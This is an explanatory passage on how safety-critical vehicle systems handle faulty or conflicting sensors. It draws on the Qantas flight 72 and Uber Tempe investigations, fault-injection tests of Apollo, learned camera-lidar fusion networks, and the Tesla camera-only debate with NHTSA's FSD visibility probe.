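On flight 72, a faulty unit sent brief false spikes for sensor 1 and labeled them as valid. One spike started the hold but ended within a second, so step 3 did not apply. Another spike was present when the hold ended, with sensor 1 reading 50.6 degrees and sensor 2 reading 2.3. The computers accepted the average of about 26 degrees and moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees to push the nose down. After the spike passed, the limit in step 1 prolonged the error by letting the false value fall only gradually. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

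A plain median would have ignored both spikes, because sensors 2 and 3 were working. But it would also have kept the voting weakness that the 1991 test flight exposed, and Airbus introduced another flaw when it fixed that weakness.

In its safety assessment, Airbus rated two units failing together as extremely improbable and concluded that the rule could withstand any failure of a single unit. Neither Airbus nor the unit's maker had come across a unit that sent frequent spikes. The ATSB found that engineers could probably have caught the flaw by systematically testing all types of input in each mode of the rule, and especially in the transitions between modes. Flight 72 was the only known case of the flaw being exposed in more than 28 million flight hours.

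### Lost history and delayed braking in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determined that the probable cause was that the car's human operator failed to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

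NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a car whose lidar, radar and cameras were all working. Its software used a priority scheme that favored certain sensors and more recent observations. The software sorted each object into a class, such as vehicle, bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's past positions. If the class changed, the software stopped using the past positions. It treated anything in the "other" class as stationary.

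| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
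| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it was not designed to assume that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk, although it could sometimes predict this from a steadily tracked walking speed. The sensors had been recording her position for more than five seconds, and a tracker that ignored the labels and connected those positions might well have shown an object moving toward the car's lane. A post on a system-safety mailing list, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, argues that a hazard review should have caught the unsuitable categories, which did not allow for a rule that reacts to any object on a collision course.

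The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason, so it had programmed the software to delay emergency braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the software would brake at its permitted maximum of 7 m/s² only if doing so could prevent the collision. It could not, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was traveling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

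Besides the delay, Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, 5 m/s² per second, also kept the car from slowing. At that rate, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, which was longer than it had left. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that without the delay, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph with this limit, and at about 23 mph with the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later. Keeping her motion history could have made a bigger difference, because the car might have started braking seconds earlier.

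### Injecting faults into Baidu's Apollo

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested how Apollo, self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, responds to sensor faults. Their tool, FADE, simulates 16 kinds of camera fault and eight kinds of lidar fault. For each kind, they generated 100 traffic scenarios and ran Apollo with and without the fault. They counted a violation only if Apollo drove safely without the fault but made a mistake with it, such as hitting an object, blocking other traffic, running a red light or failing to reach its destination.

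FADE also searches for harmful versions of each fault. It keeps the settings that bring the car closest to a collision or push it furthest off its normal path, then varies them and tries again. The results below are averaged over ten runs and appear to be counts out of 100 scenarios. Because of the search, they measure how often FADE could find a harmful version of a fault, not how often the fault would cause trouble on the road.

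| Lidar fault | Violations | Camera fault | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted out of position | 95.0 | Broken lens | 34.2 |
| Shifted out of position | 90.6 | Color noise | 33.3 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 87.4 | Overexposure | 28.1 |
| Rain, snow or dirt on the surface | 85.8 | Covered lens | 25.8 |
| Signals from other lidars | 78.6 | Blur | 25.0 |
| Strong light | 65.7 | Mud spots | 24.9 |
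| Lost laser beams | 60.8 | Snow on the lens | 22.6 |
| Circuit noise | 51.0 | Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 |

Among the other camera faults, a shift in color balance caused 9.4 violations, ice 2.7 and dust 1.8. The remaining five, including mist and a tilted or shifted camera, each caused fewer than one. Lidar faults caused about 77 violations on average, and camera faults about 14.

Tian and colleagues attribute the gap to how Apollo uses each sensor. It relies on the lidar for the positions and distances it needs to avoid obstacles, and uses the camera mainly to identify objects. Turning the lidar by 2 degrees makes a car 50 meters away appear about 1.7 meters to one side, roughly half a lane. Turning the camera does much less harm because the lidar still supplies the correct position. Camera errors matter more for traffic lights. A reddish tint made Apollo stop at green lights, and a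 yellowish one made it mistake yellow for green.

There is no common scale for comparing a tilted lidar with a dusty lens, so the averages do not prove that lidar faults are over five times as dangerous. The results also depend on how the researchers define each fault. Rain on both the lens and the lidar caused 38.7 violations, fewer than the 85.8 for the lidar fault that also includes snow and dirt. Tilting allows a fairer comparison because the researchers applied it to both sensors, and the gap was even larger, with 95 violations for the lidar and 0.6 for the camera.

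Tests on a real car support the general pattern. The researchers tried to recreate selected violations, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, about 80% of the violations caused by a tilted or shifted lidar happened again, as did about 60% of those caused by a covered or spotted camera lens. The average was 92% when strong light shone into both sensors, so that neither could make up for the other.

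Apollo processes camera and lidar data with separate deep-learning models, then combines the results. In the public source code of Apollo 6.0, the version on the real car, the combining step consists largely of written rules. A matching algorithm pairs new detections with objects the car is already tracking. A Kalman filter updates each object's position and speed, and Dempster–Shafer combination determines its type and whether it exists. For an object's shape, the code follows a fixed priority and uses the lidar measurement whenever there is a recent one.

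FADE therefore mainly tests written fusion rules that take their input from learned detectors. Relying heavily on lidar makes sense while the lidar is accurate, but these rules apparently do too little to reduce its influence when it is not. FADE suggests that Apollo may give the lidar less weight as its beams fail, but does not measure those weights. Apollo still committed violations in about 61 of the 100 scenarios with lost beams.

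### Inspecting, testing and repairing the rules

Written rules make it possible for investigators to find the faulty step after a failure. Airbus engineers reproduced the first dive of flight 72 in simulation with two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, then identified the step that accepted the second spike. The NTSB could likewise point to Uber's rule about dropping past positions. Some rules also have guarantees that hold for every input, such as the limit on how far one bad sensor can move a median.

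Engineers can test a small rule case by case. The hold on flight 72 lasted 30 readings, so they could have exposed the flaw by testing a second spike at each of the next 30 positions, but nobody thought to do so. The ATSB points out that testing every pattern of inputs is impossible for a whole flight control system, but is easier to justify for a small change or a safety-critical function.

Engineers can also fix the specific fault. Airbus redesigned the rule so that wrong data from any one unit no longer affects it (ATSB, 2011). Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions when reclassifying it, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. The simulation does not show how much each change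 contributed, because the new software also classified the woman correctly.

Each repaired rule needs new testing because it may bring back the problem the old rule was meant to solve. Uber introduced its delay to prevent false alarms, and reported no increase in them after removing it. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms at higher speeds.

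## How a trained network weighs its sensors

Engineers can read the rule in Apollo's source code that takes an object's shape from the lidar. A learned fusion network has no such rule to read, because how much it relies on each sensor depends on millions of numbers set during training. Researchers therefore usually measure that reliance by damaging or removing a sensor and recording what the network still detects.

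### Fusion in a shared bird's-eye view

A camera image is a grid of pixels and a lidar scan is a cloud of points, so a network cannot combine them directly. Many detectors first convert both into a *bird's-eye view*, a grid of the ground around the car as it would look from above. Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFusion*, describe a detector that works this way:

1. One network turns each camera image into *features*, lists of numbers that describe what each patch of the image contains. It also estimates how far away each patch is, then uses the camera's known position to place the features on the grid.
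2. A second network computes features from the lidar points and places them on the same grid, with no need to estimate distances.
3. A fusion module combines the two sets of features. A detection network then uses the result to draw a box around each object.

The fusion module performs two calculations:

G = mix(F_camera, F_lidar)

F_fused = σ(W × average(G)) × G

The first step multiplies the camera and lidar features by learned weights and adds them up. These weights are the same in every grid cell and in both sunshine and fog. The second step averages each mixed feature over the whole grid and multiplies the averages by a learned table, W. The function σ then converts each result to a value between 0 and 1, which gives one scaling factor per feature.

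The scaling factors change with the scene, but each one applies to the whole grid, after the camera and lidar data have been mixed. If glare has ruined one patch of the image, this module can't turn down the camera in that patch alone.

### Fusion by cross-attention

*Cross-attention* lets a network choose which parts of one sensor's data to combine with each part of another's. In a typical design, the network computes a *query* from each lidar feature. From each patch of the camera image, it computes a *key*, which it compares with the query, and a *value*, which holds the information to pass on. The better a patch's key matches the query, the larger the share of its value in the result:

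Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of all the queries, keys and values. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ, K with its rows and columns swapped, gives a match score for every pair of query and key. Dividing by the square root of d, the count of numbers in each query, keeps long queries from producing huge scores. Softmax then turns each query's scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

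Suppose three camera patches have match scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give them shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. If a reflection in the lens raises the third score from 0 to 3, that patch's share jumps to 67%. If thick fog makes the three patches look the same, each gets a third. The shares still add up to 100%, so the network gives the camera data full weight even though none of it is useful.

Some designs adjust how much of a sensor's contribution to use. In one version that Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) tested in *SB-BEVFUSION*, the network multiplies the camera's contribution by a single learned number between 0 and 1, then adds it to the lidar features. That number is fixed after training, so it doesn't change when the camera lens is muddy.

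Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, criticize both approaches because their weights depend on the content of the features and not on the physical condition of the sensor. But the sensor's condition can affect the features. An overexposed patch looks different from ordinary asphalt, so a network could learn to give it less weight, but only if its training includes enough overexposed images and penalizes it for relying on them.

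### Why clean data produce modality dominance

*Modality dominance* means that a trained network relies mostly on one modality. It can develop because relying on the better sensor is the right choice while every sensor works.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to a car from a lidar reading with a typical error of 0.1 meters and a camera estimate with a typical error of 2 meters. If the errors are independent, the most accurate combination weights each source by one over its squared error, which gives the lidar 99.75% and the camera 0.25%. Training on clean recordings would push the network toward these weights. If the lidar then fails and its input drops to zero, the network will place a car 40 meters away at 0.0025 × 40 = 0.1 meters.

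A Kalman filter uses similar weights, but an engineer can adjust its settings when a sensor becomes less accurate, which isn't possible with the network in this example. Real networks are far more complicated, and the way they are trained makes one sensor's dominance worse. Training improves a network by correcting its errors, so once the lidar has removed most of them, few are left for improving the camera features.

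A detector's design can also make one sensor dominate. Liang and colleagues point out that many earlier detectors used lidar points, or objects found by lidar, to select which parts of the camera image to process. If the lidar misses an object, such a detector never processes the part of the image that shows it.

Tao and colleagues report that TransFuser, a driving network that uses cross-attention, relies more on its camera than on its lidar in cities, and vision-language-action models often rely more on images than on their instructions.

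### Early measurements

Researchers usually score detectors by *mean average precision* (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are correct. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) removed all lidar points from driving recordings but left the images intact. Three detectors that normally scored 46.9, 61.0 and 66.9 on the nuScenes dataset all fell to 0. A camera-only detector scored 34.9 on the same dataset, so the images contained plenty of usable information.

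In a second test, each object had a 50% chance of losing its lidar points, as can happen with a dark, wet car that reflects little laser light. A lidar-only detector's score halved, from 56.8 to 28.4. Two of the fusion detectors did little better, falling from 61.0 to 34.0 and from 46.9 to 21.3, although the cameras still showed the objects missing from the lidar data.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024) also found that the fusion models they tested scored zero without lidar. They therefore kept only the lidar points in a 90-degree wedge in front of the car.

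| mAP | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras and a wedge of lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 62.5 | 7.9 |
| TransFusion | 64.5 | 57.6 | 3.4 |

Without a full lidar scan, BEVFusion lost 89% of its accuracy and TransFusion lost 95%, but both lost only about a tenth without cameras. (Two research groups named their detectors BEVFusion, and the scores suggest that this is not the one by Liang and colleagues.) Xie and colleagues tested a version of BEVFusion trained on cameras alone, which scored 35.6. The version trained on both sensors scored 7.9, even with some lidar data, so it had not learned to use its images well without a full lidar scan.

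Networks dominated by lidar should cope well with a bad camera, and these mostly did. But when Xie and colleagues darkened the images, BEVFusion scored 67.9 on a broader detection measure, slightly below the 69.3 of a version trained on lidar alone. Mohan (2026), in *Perception Beyond the Visible*, describes the same problem in networks that label every part of a scene, where adding a corrupted sensor can give worse results than using one good sensor. A reasonable minimum standard, proposed with the 2022 benchmark, is that a fusion system with one failed sensor should do no worse than a system built for the remaining sensor alone.

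Liang and colleagues' results help separate the effects of design and training. They tested detectors on scenes in which some objects had lost their lidar points, before and after training the detectors on similar scenes. The lidar network used in both designs below scored 34.6 by itself.

| mAP with objects missing from the lidar data | Ordinary training | Training with missing objects |
|---|---|---|
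| TransFusion, which uses lidar to search the image | 38.1 | 37.2 |
| Liang and colleagues' BEVFusion | 40.8 | 50.3 |

Connecting the camera to the grid independently of the lidar helped only a little under ordinary training. The extra training added almost ten points for BEVFusion but did not help TransFusion, which still needed lidar to find the relevant part of the image. At least in this comparison, the detector needed both a camera branch that could work without lidar and training that taught it to use that branch.

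### Training with sensors removed

Removing a sensor at random during training is a simple way to discourage a network from relying too heavily on one sensor. The network then has to find objects with the remaining sensors, so it cannot reduce its errors by improving its use of lidar alone.

Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, removed sensors with a probability of 15% during training. Their detector scored 74.9 on nuScenes with both sensors, about 64 without its cameras (85.2% of the full score) and about 50 without its lidar (67.3%). These scores are far above the zeros of 2022, but the study does not show how much of the improvement came from removing sensors during training. MambaFusion also combines data from eight successive frames and adjusts each sensor's weight across the grid, using signs of reliability such as the density of lidar points.

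Essl and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they started from an existing detector, BEVFusion. They trained their version, SB-BEVFusion, on every scene with both sensors, with lidar only and with cameras only. If a sensor is missing, the detector skips fusion and passes the other sensor's features straight to the layers that find objects. UniBEV, in the last column, is another detector built for missing sensors.

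| mAP | BEVFusion | SB-BEVFusion | UniBEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors | 66.9 | 67.4 | 64.2 |
| Lidar only | 56.4 | 64.5 | 58.2 |
| Cameras only | 1.1 | 20.0 | 35.0 |

The new training raised the camera-only score from 1.1 to 20.0 without reducing accuracy when both sensors worked. The new score is still well below the 35.6 of the BEVFusion version that Xie and colleagues tested with camera-only training. One likely reason is that Essl and colleagues retrained only the later layers and did not change the network that processes the images.

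SB-BEVFusion also has to detect that a sensor is missing before it can skip fusion. A loose cable is easy to detect, but a camera facing low sun still delivers images on time, so the network would keep combining them with the lidar data.

Training for a missing sensor may not prepare a network for a damaged one. MambaFusion scored 46.0 in a standard corruption test that removed part of its lidar's field of view, lower than the score of about 50 it got with no lidar. Perhaps the network had learned to handle an empty lidar scan but treated the gaps in a partial one as empty road.

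Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, address damaged sensors directly. They add small networks to a finished detector to correct its camera and lidar features just before fusion:

repaired features = original features + γ × correction

The number γ starts at zero, so the detector's output is unchanged until training begins. Training changes only the added networks. On a test with 20 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, the average score for detecting cars rose from 73.7 to 77.0, with no loss on clean data. The score in snow rose from 34.6 to 54.7. This gain is useful when a company does not want to retrain its detector, but RoboFusion, a system designed for corrupted data, has a reported score of about 85 in the same snow test.

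### A gate that responds to damage

Tao and colleagues' driving network, VG-SAF, estimates how reliable each part of each sensor's data is before combining the data, so it can ignore a muddy patch of the camera image and still use the rest.

The network needs examples of good and bad data, and labeling these by hand would take far too long. Tao and colleagues instead simulate eight kinds of camera fault and five kinds of lidar fault. Since their software creates the damage, it can also produce a map of where the damage is, with a value M from 0 for an untouched spot to 1 for a destroyed one. The network sees clean and damaged versions of the same scene and learns to output an unreliability score, V, for every spot. The target for the damaged version is:

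V_target = V_clean × e^(αM)

For most outputs α is 3, so the score should be about 4.5 times its clean value where the data are half destroyed and 20 times where they are completely destroyed. For the part that detects objects in lidar data, α is 4.6, so the score should rise to at most about 100 times its clean value.

VG-SAF uses these scores in two ways. One is a *local gate*, which multiplies the features in each cell by e^(−ηV), where V is the cell's score and η is a learned positive number. If η were 0.1, a cell with a score of 1 would keep 90% of its strength, while one with a score of 20 would keep 14%. Because η is positive, a higher unreliability score can never increase a cell's weight.

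The network also calculates an overall *trust* value for each sensor, based on the score that separates the most reliable quarter of its cells from the rest. A few spots of mud hardly change this value, because the best quarter of the image is still clean. Damage across the whole image lowers it, and the other sensor's trust rises by the same amount. The final weight of each cell is its sensor's trust multiplied by its local gate.

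Two further design choices counter modality dominance. Each sensor's trust value stays between 0.15 and 0.85, so this value alone cannot exclude either sensor. During training, a small penalty pushes the two values toward an even split whenever both sensors are undamaged.

### Driving with damaged sensors

Tao and colleagues ran closed-loop tests of VG-SAF in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometers in six towns. On each route, a randomly chosen fault affected the camera, the lidar or both for the whole drive. The researchers repeated the full set of routes three times.

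CARLA's *driving score* is the percentage of the route the car completes, multiplied by a number that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction, such as a collision or running a red light. A car that completes 80% of a route with a multiplier of 0.5 scores 40.

The table gives each method's average driving score and its standard deviation over the three runs. Equal-weight fusion gives the camera and lidar features the same fixed weight.

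| Method | Camera corrupted | Lidar corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 18.4 ± 6.1 | – | – |
| Lidar only | – | 16.8 ± 6.5 | – |
| Equal-weight fusion | 14.7 ± 5.8 | 16.2 ± 6.0 | 10.8 ± 5.2 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 ± 7.3 | 36.4 ± 6.8 | 24.5 ± 7.0 |
| VG-SAF | **42.6 ± 5.9** | **44.9 ± 5.4** | **38.2 ± 6.1** |

When the camera was corrupted, equal-weight fusion, which also had a working lidar, scored 3.7 points below the camera-only model. That gap is smaller than the variation between runs, so it does not prove that adding the lidar made driving worse. But the lidar did not bring the benefit that a second, working sensor should.

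Averaging did much better in Essl and colleagues' tests, where it held up best overall among the fusion methods they tried, though by a small margin. One study scored object detection on recorded data and the other scored driving, which may explain part of the difference, and so may training. Essl and colleagues had trained the later layers of their network to work with either sensor alone, so those layers may have worked better when one of the two averaged inputs was poor.

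VG-SAF beat TransFuser by 10.5 points with a corrupted camera, 8.5 with a corrupted lidar and 13.7 with both. On one dark route, TransFuser mistook gravel beside the road for drivable surface and left the road at a curve, while VG-SAF stayed on it. VG-SAF was still far from safe. With a corrupted camera, it completed 91% of the average route, but infractions cut its score by about half (a multiplier of 0.51).

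A separate test supports the idea that the gate itself matters. Tao and colleagues switched off all or part of the gate and measured the error in VG-SAF's planned path. When both sensors had about half their data damaged, the typical error was 1.3 meters without the gate, 0.4 meters with only the trust values and 0.3 meters with the full gate. The test probably exaggerates the gate's benefit, because the rest of the network had learned to work with the gate and would have adapted if trained without it.

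The driving scores leave a similar doubt. The other methods had the same training data as VG-SAF, but Tao and colleagues do not say whether those methods were also trained on the simulated faults. If they were not, some of VG-SAF's lead may come from that extra training. The comparison also leaves out other fusion methods designed for bad weather and sensor faults, so the results show an advantage only over ordinary fusion.

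The comparison also lacks the most useful baselines. The camera-only model drove with a corrupted camera and the lidar-only model with a corrupted lidar, so the results don't show how well the car could have driven on its healthy sensor alone. There are also no scores for undamaged sensors, so readers can't tell how much each fault reduced performance.

### Where the gate falls short

The gate responds more strongly to lidar damage than to camera damage. With 90% of the lidar data destroyed, the average weight on lidar cells fell from 0.25 to 0.01. With the same damage to the camera, the average weight on camera cells fell only from 0.50 to 0.38, still higher than the 0.34 for the undamaged lidar. These weights are not exact measures of influence, because the features they multiply can differ in size. But when both sensors were damaged, the camera's weight rose as the damage got worse, which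 is the wrong response to a failing camera.

The gate hardly reacts to a shift in color, which raised the camera's unreliability score by only about 10%. Each of the other 12 faults at least tripled the affected sensor's score. Tao and colleagues did not test whether this weak response to color affects driving. It could matter at traffic lights, because color tints made Apollo misread them in the FADE tests.

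When the signal is lost entirely and an image is completely black or white, the network is so far outside its normal range that the gate can no longer identify which parts of the data are reliable. Tao and colleagues suggest adding a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback. A basic check for blank images would catch many such failures, so this problem is easier to fix than the weak response to color.

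All these results come from simulation. The test routes were new to the network and some faults were more severe than in training, but all the faults were of the same 13 types. Real dirt and glare may look different from the simulated faults, and they come and go during a drive instead of lasting for a whole route.

Even a perfect damage detector would only sometimes resolve the conflict over the person-sized object that appears in the lidar data but not in the camera image. If low sun has hidden a pedestrian from the camera, the gate should reduce the camera's weight and make the lidar detection count for more, because overexposure is one of the faults it learned to recognize. If the object is a cloud of exhaust, though, both sensors are working properly, so training on sensor damage gives the gate no basis for reducing the lidar's weight.

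Mirrors create the same difficulty for robots. In *Safe-Night VLA* (2026), a reflection in a mirror looks like a real object in the image from a robot's color camera, but not in the image from its thermal camera. The color camera is undamaged and its image is sharp, so a check for blur, dirt or glare would find nothing wrong. A thermal camera records heat radiation, and ordinary glass reflects little of it, so the reflection of a warm object mostly disappears from the thermal image. The robot can use this difference only if it has learned in training to give the thermal image more weight when the two disagree about a reflection. This would not work for every mirror, because polished metal reflects heat well and the reflection could look like a real object in both images.

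People can also deceive sensors deliberately, and a network that has practiced only on accidental faults may give the false data full weight.

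## Driving with cameras alone

A carmaker can avoid conflicts between cameras, lidar and radar by fitting only cameras. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), now relies on cameras and neural networks while a human driver supervises. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that this makes the cars safer.

### The sensor contention argument

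In August 2025, Musk wrote that lidar and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention", and asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" (Electrek, *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving*, 2025).

No fixed answer works well for Musk's question of which sensor a car should follow when radar and cameras disagree. A car that always follows its radar will brake for every false echo, but if it always follows its cameras, it gains nothing from the radar. Engineers could weigh the two according to conditions, but they seldom know the sensors' error rates well enough to do so.

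Older car radars make the problem worse because they measure height poorly, so a steel bridge over the road may return much the same echo as a stopped truck. Suppose a car passes 1,000 bridges and overhead signs for every stopped vehicle in its lane. The odds that an echo comes from a vehicle are then 1 to 1,000. If the cameras miss 60% of vehicles in glare and show a clear road, the odds fall to 0.6 to 1,000. With the losses used earlier (1,000 for a collision, 10 for braking hard and 1 for slowing gently), even slowing gently is worthwhile only if the chance of a vehicle is above about 1.25 in 1,000. The car should therefore carry on, as it would without the radar, even in glare.

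A sharper radar that rules out 99% of the bridges would leave ten bridges for every stopped vehicle. In glare, the odds of a stopped vehicle would be 0.6 to 10, or about 6%, and the car should brake hard. In clear weather, when the cameras miss only 1% of vehicles, the odds would be 0.01 to 10 and the car should keep going. This radar would therefore affect the car's decision only when the cameras were working poorly.

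Musk conceded much the same point in a 2021 message to Electrek's editor, writing that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but he said that no such radar existed. The editor pointed him to some existing models, and Musk did not reply. Waymo's cars now carry six high-resolution radars, according to Electrek.

Electrek also quotes a reply from the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain, who says that combining noisy sensors gives a better estimate than any one of them. This is true for two measurements of the same distance, which a Kalman filter can average. Combining sensors helps less when one detects a truck and the other detects nothing, because the car still has to either brake or keep going.

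Poor fusion can do harm, as it did when Xie and colleagues ran tests with darkened images. The bad data came from the camera, so the result supports Musk's general point but not Tesla's choice to keep the cameras. False braking also does indirect harm, because it tempts engineers to make the car slower to react, as Uber did before the Tempe crash.

A second type of sensor also adds expense and engineering work. Miller explains in *Seeing Like a Sedan* that a carmaker that leaves out lidar doesn't have to find a supplier for it, install it, replace it or deal with its failures. In 2019, a Waymo car might have carried over $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's cameras and computer added perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a car. The low cost let Tesla put its hardware in ordinary customers' cars. By 2019, it had collected over a billion miles of driving data, compared with roughly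 10 million for Waymo.

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, added that road builders design signs and traffic lights for human eyes. He called lidar a "crutch" that gives engineers a false sense of progress. A car needs good computer vision whatever other sensors it has, and engineers who spend time aligning lidar with camera data have less time to improve it. But a camera may still miss a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, even if it reads every sign correctly.

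### Waymo's reply

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, responded to the case for using only cameras in a talk in August 2026. According to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, he agreed that people drive with only their eyes, and called cameras a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human performance. But he said "weak sensing" makes safety level off too early for a driverless car meant to be much safer than a person.

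Such a ceiling could arise if some of a camera-only car's serious errors happen when the images contain no usable trace of the object. If these are a tenth of its serious errors, perfect software could remove the other nine-tenths and make the car ten times safer, but further training could not make it any safer. If they are 1%, the limit would be a hundredfold improvement, which might be enough.

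Public data do not show how large that share is. Mathews (2025), in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*, describes Waymo videos in which lidar detected people about to enter the road when the cameras had not. The videos suggest that the share is above zero for Waymo's own cameras and software, but Waymo chose them, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Srikanth Thirumalai, the Waymo vice president who showed them, said a statistical comparison with other companies' systems was impossible because there were no comparable safety metrics.

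Dolgov also said that the sensors are "not backups to each other", because each contributes something the others lack. The comparison by Cao and colleagues fits this, since each of their detectors found objects the other missed. Dolgov did mention one case where a second sensor works as a backup, when a leaf or branch covers a camera. He expects lidar prices to keep falling, so the 2019 price gap is a poor guide to future costs.

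Musk gave a weak example of the harm from contention between sensors. He said it was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways, but Electrek points out that Waymo had been running driverless tests with employees on freeways in three cities for years. His claim that rain, snow and dust scatter lidar pulses was better supported. Tesla's cameras also have trouble in bad weather, and the terms of its robotaxi service warn that rides may be limited or unavailable.

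A camera-only car can make up for weak sensing by driving more slowly. Miller notes that human drivers usually slow down in glare and that a camera-only car should too, while a car with lidar can keep its speed. But the camera-only car first has to recognize that its cameras have become unreliable.

### What can still conflict

Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, has eight cameras, and their images can conflict. Low sun may wash out one camera's image while a neighboring camera still shows a car at the edge of its view. Successive images from the same camera can also conflict. Ernst Dickmanns, a German engineer who built self-driving sedans in the 1990s, measured distance partly by comparing frames. If another car suddenly cut in, his system needed several frames to locate it, and that delay was dangerous at highway speed.

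A modern network can estimate distance from a single image, but it relies on patterns learned in training, such as the usual size of a car. These patterns may not hold for an unusual vehicle, or for a truck with a picture of a road on its rear doors. Maps can also be wrong. Musk rejects detailed maps because a car that depends on them may fail when the road changes, but a car without them still needs a route, which may lead to a closed street.

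Adding a sensor does not always solve these problems. Miller cites two fatal crashes in Florida as evidence of the limits of vision. In 2016 and 2019, Teslas on Autopilot, the company's simpler driver-assistance system, hit white trailers crossing the road against a bright sky. Tesla was still fitting radar to its cars at the time, but the radar did not prevent either crash.

The harder problem for a camera-only car is detecting when its cameras have missed something. A patch of uniform gray in an image could be fog, an empty sky or the side of a trailer. If a radar reports a vehicle 60 meters ahead and the image shows none, the car has evidence that one of its sensors is wrong and can slow down before working out which. Without radar, the car has no conflicting reading to warn it.

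Tesla therefore has to use the camera data to judge whether those data are good enough. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), says in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that Tesla developed a "degradation detection system" when it began removing radar. NHTSA suspects that this system is defective. A later section covers how such monitors work.

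### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes, each after a Tesla using FSD entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in November 2023.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, and renumbered it EA26002. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one, and the case covered about 3.2 million cars. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reported that the agency was examining six more crashes for a possible link. In 2024, NHTSA had asked whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility. The alleged defect was now more specific, namely that FSD failed to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver.

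In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system did not recognize common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar might have helped, because it usually detects vehicles well through dust or fog. But a coarse radar could have confused a stationary vehicle's echo with one from a bridge or sign. The pedestrian would have been harder for radar to detect than a vehicle.

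Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detector on June 28, 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It would not necessarily have prevented them, because an earlier warning helps only if the driver has time to react, and a car at 65 mph covers about 29 meters every second.

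Tesla said in April 2025 that another advance, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA did not know which cars had it or when they got it. Even if the technique works as described, it should help less in fog and dust, which scatter or block light before it reaches the camera.

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One is for the emails, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", a document Tesla had already submitted. NHTSA calls the document particularly relevant to Tesla's changes to the degradation detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. The title seems to fit Electrek's earlier report that Tesla engineers tried to persuade Musk to keep radar. But the document is not public, and its title does not establish that anyone at Tesla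 thought radar would have prevented these crashes.

NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether Musk's public statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" is accurate. The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to step in.

Tesla had until August 12 to reply. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a recall or of a decision to close the case.

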